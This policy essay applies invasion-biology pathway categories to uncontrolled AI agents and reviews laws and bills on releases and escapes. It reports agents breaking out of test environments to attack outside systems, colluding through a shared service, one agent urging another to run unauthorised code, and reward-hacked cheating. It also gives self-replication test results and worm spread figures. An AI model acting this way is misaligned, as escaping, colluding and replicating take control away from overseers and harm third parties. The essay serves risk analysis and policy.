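Better forecasts of which species will arrive could help with early detection. *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* called in 2015 for tools to predict which species would become invasive once a corridor connected two regions. The Nautilus article *Which Fish Species Will Invade the Mediterranean Next?* (2026) describes a study by zoologists at Tel Aviv University that uses the features of fish that have already come through the canal to predict the next ones. Divers and fishers could watch for those species near the canal, though even a fish found early would be hard to remove from open water.

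### Why nobody has taken responsibility

The company that dug the canal finished it more than a century before these treaties existed. Egypt took over the company's assets and obligations in 1956 and has controlled every enlargement since, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible today. But a country seeking compensation would have to show that a particular species swam through the canal rather than arriving by ship, and that the species, rather than warming or overfishing, caused the damage. It might also have to show that the species arrived after Egypt's duty began. The evidence for the canal's overall effect is much stronger than the evidence for any single claim.

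The costs and benefits also fall on different countries. Egypt earns the tolls and would have to pay for a barrier, while much of the benefit would go to Israel, Lebanon, Cyprus, Turkey and Greece. Egypt has some reason to act, since its own Mediterranean waters contain 266 alien species. European governments could press Egypt harder, but most ships using the canal are travelling to or from European ports, so delays would affect their trade too.

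A surcharge on canal tolls could pay for a trial of a salt barrier, and shipping companies and their customers would bear much of the cost. Egypt sets the tolls, so it would have to agree. It might agree more readily if other countries offered to share the cost without first asking it to accept blame.

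## Do the six categories fit the ways AI agents could become uncontrolled?

Ecologists designed the six categories for living things, but the categories also describe fairly well how an AI agent might first become uncontrolled. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and one is uncontrolled if it keeps running and no person can direct or stop it. The categories describe an uncontrolled agent's later spread less well, because software has no native range and an agent can look for a new route when people close the old one.

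Under this definition, an agent that breaks into a bank on a criminal's orders is not uncontrolled, because the criminal can still stop it. It would become uncontrolled if the criminal could no longer do so. Most AI companies run their best models on computers they control, so they can stop an agent that uses one. They lose this ability if someone else obtains the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because whoever has a copy can run it on other computers.

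### Invasion biology in AI research

AI researchers have borrowed from invasion biology before. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a population model from ecology to estimate when a group of agents would grow or die out. But no published work appears to apply the six CBD categories to AI agents, so the mapping below is new and untested.

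| Category | Counterpart for AI agents | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Someone publishes a model's weights or sets an agent loose on purpose | The publisher, or the person who launches the agent |
| Escape | An agent or a model's weights get out of a developer's systems | The developer |
| Contaminant | Harmful behaviour is hidden in a model, dataset or add-on that someone wanted | The supplier |
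| Stowaway | Harmful instructions travel in ordinary messages or software | The operator of the message or software service |
| Corridor | Agents reach each other, or new systems, through shared infrastructure | The operator of the infrastructure |
| Unaided | An agent copies itself from one machine to the next | Possibly the owners of the machines |

### Release and escape

The clearest example of a release would be an agent that someone launches to spread by itself, with no way to recall it. Researchers have tested something close to this in a closed network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that used an AI model to work out how to attack each machine. The model had public weights and ran on a single local graphics processor, so no AI company could have switched it off.

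Publishing weights is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from published models, and that misuse of these models is harder for developers to monitor. It estimates that public models are only four to eight months behind the best private ones. Still, a developer who publishes weights usually expects people to run the model under their own control, much as a nursery expects customers to keep a shrub in the garden. The CBD scheme classifies by purpose, so if a user lost control of an agent, that would count as an escape.

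It still makes sense to call publication a release, because publication is the last point at which one party can decide whether the weights circulate. The publisher can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Two incidents from July 2026 resemble escapes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills on systems meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were looking for answers to their test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days.

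The other incident began with a human mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents were like zoo animals that get through a fence on their own, whereas Anthropic's models were like animals whose keeper left the gate open.

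Neither company had permanently lost control. OpenAI ended test runs and quarantined the weights of the main model involved. But its agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and its security monitoring did not trigger an alert until 19 July. For those 11 days OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know it needed to. A captive muskrat that gets into a river counts as an escape even if a trapper catches it the next week. The escape category is useful for AI because it also covers failures of confinement that people manage to reverse.

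### Contaminants and stowaways

Suppose a company installs an add-on to help its agent book travel, and hidden code in the add-on makes the agent send files to a stranger. The hidden code is a contaminant because the company chose the add-on but not the code, much as the importer of infested maples chose the trees but not the pests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is about dormant compromises like this one.

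Unwanted behaviour can also develop inside a model without anyone planting it. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one training run. OpenAI wanted a capable model, but the training had also rewarded some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the hacking tests.

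This second case fits the category only loosely, because a tendency acquired in training is part of the model itself. It is more like the vigour of a garden plant than a larva in a tree trunk, which an inspector can find and remove. The hidden code in the add-on fits better because it is separate and someone could remove it.

The closest tested case of a stowaway is text that spreads between AI email assistants, which Cohen and colleagues studied. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites their work and distinguishes it from a model copying itself. The text contains no model weights and does nothing until an AI system reads it, so it could turn an existing agent against its owner but could not start a new agent on a machine that has none.

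The boundary between contaminants and stowaways is no clearer for AI agents than it is for beetles. Harmful instructions are contaminants if they are hidden in a report that an employee asked for, and stowaways if they are in a junk message that passes through the same inbox. An investigator who finds the instructions later may not be able to tell which document the agent read first.

### Corridors and unaided spread

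The OpenAI incident also included something like a corridor. Agents that were supposed to work separately used the company's shared internal service for installing software as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the METR investigation. They shared discoveries, divided up work and took on goals from one another. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead.

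Like a canal, the service existed for another purpose and had a single operator, who could close it or add a barrier. The main difference is that a fish that swims through a canal ends up on the other side, whereas these agents mostly passed information to each other and gained access to distant systems.

Companies also deliberately build systems that let agents talk to one another, and OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work this way. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents used behaviour learned in that training where they were not supposed to. A network designed for agents is more like a wildlife bridge than a canal, because its builder wants the traffic and only needs to keep some of it out.

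Unaided spread has the closest biological parallel. In the worm experiments, people started the first copy and the program made the rest, much as the raccoon dog spread through Europe after its release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (62 per cent) and reached up to seven generations. The network was deliberately vulnerable, so we can infer little from the result about how far such a worm would spread in a well-defended company.

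### What tests of self-replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself without help. It covers obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and were weaker at installing copies and keeping them running.

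RepliBench scores each skill separately, so these figures don't give the chance of completing the whole process. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

Pan and colleagues tested a more complete process in another 2025 study. A published model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the target machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares this study with RepliBench and concludes that their results point in opposite directions. Neither study showed an agent replicating repeatedly while also having to acquire resources and avoid detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that systems at the time could not combine all the necessary skills.

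Results from later in 2026 have made part of that judgement out of date. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a target machine and install a working copy of a model there. The table shows results for six of the ten models they tested. The published success rates leave out runs that ended because the model refused the task, but the last column includes them.

| Model | Successful runs | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
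|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (public weights) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (public weights) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rate without refusals better measures what a model can do, since people can remove the refusals from a published model. Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because they could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers.

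Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes and involved no further human input, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and no additional defences, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target.

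Most recently, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether models could spread across cheaper equipment, such as smart ovens, television boxes and other household devices. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

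They estimate that such a replicator might take days to double in number. It would still be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off.

These tests show that agents can complete the first two of the four stages of an invasion, transport and introduction, under easy conditions. They don't show that agents can achieve the third, establishment, because no test measured whether the copies could survive for long while people tried to remove them.

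It is also unclear how often agents would try to replicate without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of spontaneous attempts in its report on models released up to October 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a group of computers. Both findings can be right, since Zhang and colleagues created conditions that encouraged copying.

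### Stolen weights

None of the six categories clearly covers the theft of a model's weights, which the developer did not release. The nearest precedent is the mink that activists let out of fur farms, which Harrower and colleagues count as escapes. By the same rule, stolen weights are also an escape.

But the activists wanted the mink to live free, whereas a thief probably wants to use the model and keep it under control. The theft creates an uncontrolled agent only if the thief sets one loose or loses control of it. A thief also takes only a copy, so the developer may not notice the theft.

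An agent could multiply without any weights moving. Crawley and Tanaka describe agents using stolen access codes to start more agents on a company's own service, or recruiting agents that are already running. The first is theft of a service, and the second resembles a change of allegiance more than a movement. Because the six categories classify routes, they are of little use for describing either case.

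### Agents can change their route

The CBD scheme considers only people's intentions. Hulme and colleagues' scale from deliberate to accidental introductions therefore does not cover the aims of the thing that spreads. This omission does not matter for organisms such as barnacles, but it leaves out part of what happened in the AI incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both let agents out by accident, but OpenAI's agents were working around controls, while Anthropic's models were apparently following a mistaken description of where they were.

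Aims also affect what happens when someone closes a pathway. Fish stopped by a salt barrier in the Suez Canal would not look for another route, but AI agents might. Engineers rebuilt the shared service in early July, which wiped the message board OpenAI's agents had created, and by 8 July agents had found another way to create one. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, some agents downloaded a model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

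A government that closes a pathway for species can usually expect arrivals by that route to fall without a rise elsewhere. If it closed a pathway for AI agents, it would have to check whether they had switched to another. Counts of past incidents by category would also be less useful for predicting future incidents than they are for species, because a more capable model may be able to use routes that earlier models could not.

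### Copies are cheap, but running them is not

Propagule pressure works differently for software. A model's weights can be copied with almost no effort, and every copy is as capable as the original, so one copy could be enough to found a population. A plant has to grow before it can set seed, and a small founding group carries little genetic variation.

However, a copy that isn't running does nothing, so Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems. Each one needs computing power, and agents drop out of the population when they use up their budget, lose access or get shut down. The population changes according to

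dN/dt = N(κp − μ)/τ

where N is the number of active agents, τ is the length of one round of attempts and p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds. Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the existing agents is lost in each round. The population grows only if κp is larger than μ. For example, if success doubles the population (κ = 1) and 20 per cent of agents are lost each round, p has to exceed 20 per cent.

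If the agents work separately, their chance of success, p, is the same however many there are, so a population of a thousand is no more likely to grow than a population of ten. If they cooperate, p can rise with the number of agents. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents has a 10 per cent chance of success and shrinks. Each doubling of the group's size reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent. Above about 463 agents, the chance of success passes the 20 per cent threshold and the group grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

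Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Because of it, the number of agents that arrive matters, even though agents can copy themselves easily. The figures are illustrative, and the model makes two assumptions that favour growth: computing power never runs short, and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing group of agents is near the threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but that its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

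### There is no border to cross

AI agents have no natural range, so the word "alien" applies to all of them or to none. National borders also matter little when an agent can reach four countries in less than three hours.

A better boundary would be the edge of the systems an agent has permission to use. An agent that leaves its developer's test environment crosses this boundary for the first time, which corresponds to a primary pathway. If it then copied itself between computers it had no permission to use, that would be secondary spread. This boundary would also distinguish an agent that breaks into a single nearby computer from a business agent that works in twenty countries with its customers' consent.

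Permission is not always clear, though. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but continued anyway. A company that gives an agent broad instructions may not have decided which outside systems the agent can use.

### Which categories still help?

Escape and corridor are the most useful of the six categories because each points to an organisation that can act early. In the OpenAI incident, one company ran both the models and the shared service. If an investigator recorded only the escape, the company might strengthen its test environments but overlook the service that let separate agents pool their work.

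The release category is useful as long as records distinguish publishing a model's weights from launching an agent. Someone who launches a worm intends it to spread, while thousands of people may download a published model and do nothing dangerous with it. The contaminant category points to the supplier and the stowaway category to the carrier, but investigators may often have to combine the two categories, as Saul and colleagues did for 927 European species.

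Unaided spread fits agents least well because it would cover nearly all self-replication. It would group a worm in data centres, most of which belong to a few companies, with one in smart ovens owned by millions of households. Faulkner and colleagues had a similar problem with species and divided natural dispersal into several mechanisms. For agents, it would be more helpful to divide the category by the kind of machine they run on, because that would show who could disconnect them.

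## Do deliberate release and accidental escape of AI agents call for different controls?

Deliberate release and accidental escape of AI agents call for partly different controls. Developers should assess a model's danger in much the same way whether they plan to publish it or keep it, but the controls that follow have to differ because people can ask permission before a release but not before an accident. Laws now in force mostly require companies to describe their own precautions and report failures. Several US proposals would go further, but none is law yet.

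### The case for different controls

A company decides when to publish a model's weights, so a government can require it to assess the risk and get approval first, as it might for someone who wants to release a beetle for biological control. Approval has to come first because the company can't take the model back if it discovers a danger after publishing, whereas it can still publish after a three-month delay. This is a good reason to make the company show that the model is safe enough, rather than make the government show that it is dangerous.

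Unlike a release, an escape has no planned moment before which the agent can be reviewed. A developer may run thousands of tests between one release and the next, and an agent could get out during any of them. Approving each test would be slow, so the precautions have to run all the time. Security standards make it harder for an agent to leave its test environment or for a thief to copy the weights. Monitoring limits the damage when security fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11 days before its monitoring triggered an alert. Incident reports help other companies fix the same weakness, and liability gives a developer a financial reason to do all of this well.

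Liability may work better for AI agents than for garden plants. An agency can rarely prove which pond a weed came from, whereas OpenAI's agents left behind more than 70,000 messages and files. But the developer holds those records, so a victim may need a court or a reporting law to see them. Liability is also weak protection against the worst cases, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

### The case for similar controls

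An AI agent that spreads between computers does the same damage whether someone released it deliberately or it escaped by accident. Hulme and colleagues reasoned similarly about species in 2008, when they proposed screening animals and plants before import so that officials could consider the risk of escape in advance, much as they would for a deliberate release. The equivalent for AI would be to assess a model before its developer uses it internally, or even before training it.

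How persuasive this is depends on how often confinement fails. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #79* that the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both began in supposedly secure internal environments. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

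Small risks of accidental escape add up when many companies hold dangerous models. To use invented figures, suppose that publishing a certain model carries a 20 per cent chance each year that someone loses control of a dangerous agent, while keeping it internal carries a 2 per cent chance. If ten companies each keep such a model internal, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 18 per cent a year (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A law that covered only publication would not address this risk, which is almost as large as the risk from publishing one model.

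An escape is often less harmful than a publication, but the example treats them as equally bad. In the July incidents, both developers could still stop their agents once they noticed the escapes. If companies caught half of all escapes before any serious harm, the combined risk in the example would fall to about 10 per cent.

### Can anyone still switch it off?

The developer's ability to stop the agent therefore matters as much as anyone's intentions. When a government can step in depends on whether the release was deliberate, but it needs to be more cautious if the agent is less likely to be recalled.

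| What happens | Can the developer stop it? | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a model through its own computers | Yes | Tests before launch, monitoring, and the power to withdraw the model |
| A company publishes the weights | No | A stricter assessment, and approval before publication |
| An agent gets out but the weights stay behind | Yes, once someone notices | Isolation, alerts, incident reports and a tested shutdown procedure |
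| A thief or an agent copies the weights elsewhere | No | Strong security, and an assessment before the model exists |
| Someone launches an agent to spread by itself | Usually not | A ban with criminal penalties |

AI bills use "release" for both of the first two rows, giving customers access to a model on its developer's computers and publishing its weights. In the CBD's sense, a model that customers can only use on its developer's computers is still in confinement, like an animal in a zoo that is open to visitors. A law that requires the same approval for both would be too strict for customer access or too lenient for published weights, unless the regulator applies a higher standard to published weights.

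### What companies do

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data as a precaution before publishing its weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. This precaution is likely to last longer than training a model to refuse, because users can quickly remove refusals, but someone with the missing material could train the published model on it.

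Moonshot launched the model on 23 October. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the weights became public on 4 November. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model during those 12 days. An approval rule could make such an interval compulsory, and would let someone outside the company decide whether 81 per cent was low enough.

Anthropic has applied precautions at earlier stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait resembles a quarantine for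 imported plants, because it gives staff time to find problems before the model comes into contact with more valuable systems.

These steps fit the case for similar controls, since they apply whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses the model. The case also fits a statement by Anthropic, in Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models much more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers but leave the risk of escape unchanged.

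A company can reverse any of these decisions, and its lobbying may not match its practice. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Laws in force

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Publishing the weights does not exempt them from these duties. The Act does not require a regulator's approval before a provider puts such a model on the market. The European Commission's power to fine these providers was due to start in August 2026.

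A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how to meet these duties, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that US companies have signed it. The code requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. It also waives its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but one company's decision to publish weights can then lower the security that others have to maintain.

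The Act is much clearer about models on the market than about models still in development. It excludes most research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the July incidents happened at that stage. The code, however, calls for security throughout a model's life.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists its main requirements for the largest developers as safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection. Developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. The law therefore covers both release and escape, but mainly by requiring developers to provide information. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

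AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to produce evidence that officials can check. This approach suits escapes better than published weights, because a report can help prevent the next escape but comes too late to act on once dangerous weights are public.

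Even as a reporting law, SB 53 has a large gap. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If agents broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it. Invasion biologists would lose most of their early warnings under such a rule, because a new species has usually done no damage when someone first finds it.

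### Proposals in the United States

The federal bills are recent and at different stages. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs citing models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act since its first version in July.

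*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also covers a narrower federal bill, the state and EU rules, and California's latest recommendations.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main controls | Covers |
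|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | Mostly models on the market |
| SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Release and internal use |
| California recommendations | Not law | State standards, independent testing at every stage and emergency shutdown | Release and escape |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Approval before release | Mainly release |
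| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal or external deployment, and liability for unintended actions | Release and escape |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Release and some internal risks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems | Mainly escape |

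The MONITOR Act comes closest to the permit that ecologists recommend for releases. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach to new models into law. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to treating release and escape together, because government evaluators inside the companies would test a model before staff used it as well as before customers did. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Depending on the final wording, a company in Hugging Face's position might then have a claim without showing that the developer wanted the attack or had been careless.

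The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with escapes mostly through reporting. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists theft of weights and loss of control as incidents even if no one is hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, says the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill itself, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines such a risk as one arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it does not depend on release. But the risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an agent that slowly spread through thousands of small businesses might never reach that threshold.

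*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act. The required kill switch would help with an escaped agent whose weights are still on its developer's computers. It could do little about published or stolen weights, because other people's copies don't depend on the developer.

Lawmakers are also considering more general duties. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports a Senate discussion about letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

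California may act before Congress does. Under its recommendations of 18 November, the state would set minimum standards and require independent checks during training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

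### What the rules would still miss

Most of the proposals rely on testing, but testing is a likely time for an escape, as in both July incidents. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should also set standards for where those tests take place, including tests by government evaluators and outside auditors. California's proposal to check models from training onwards comes closest to this.

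Timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If public models stay only four to eight months behind the best private ones, they will match today's best private models long before those measures start.

National approval rules also have limited reach. A US licensing requirement would not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China, and Americans could download them within hours. The EU's rules also cover foreign providers that put models on the EU market, but a fine would not remove copies already in circulation. Approval rules could still stop companies under the government's authority from publishing weights, and the delay would give others time to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

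In Europe, it is unclear who would pay for harm caused by an escaped AI agent. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software, but they apply to products on the market and compensate individuals, so a company attacked by an agent still in testing would have to rely on national law.

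### Careless deployment

Some agents could become uncontrolled even though nobody released them and no confinement failed. Suppose a small firm runs an agent on a rented server, using a published model, and gives it a payment card and the access codes to several outside services. The employee who set it up leaves, and nobody else knows that it is running or how to stop it. The firm never wanted an uncontrolled agent, but it didn't try to confine one either. Its position is much like that of someone who keeps fish in a garden pond on a flood plain, where a flood could carry them into the river.

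The rules in the table mostly do not cover this firm because they apply to the developers of the most powerful models. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that a federal draft from June would not directly cover most businesses that deploy AI. The EU's AI Act does require deployers to take steps such as assigning someone to oversee the system, but mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. Making developers liable would not fill the gap, because the model's publisher may not know that the firm exists, and the firm would have little reason to take more care if somebody else paid for its mistakes.

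EU criminal law on invasive species applies to careless owners only through their permits. Requiring a permit for every business agent would be impractical, since there could be millions of agents. A law could instead require each agent to have a named owner, a spending limit and access codes that expire unless a person renews them. The agent in the example would then stop by itself a few weeks after the employee left.

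Companies that rent out servers could check some of this, for instance by suspending an agent whose owner stopped answering messages. They are far fewer than the firms using agents, so they could serve as a checkpoint, much as ports do for ships. A firm that runs agents on its own computers would have to keep track of those agents itself, because the server companies would not see them.
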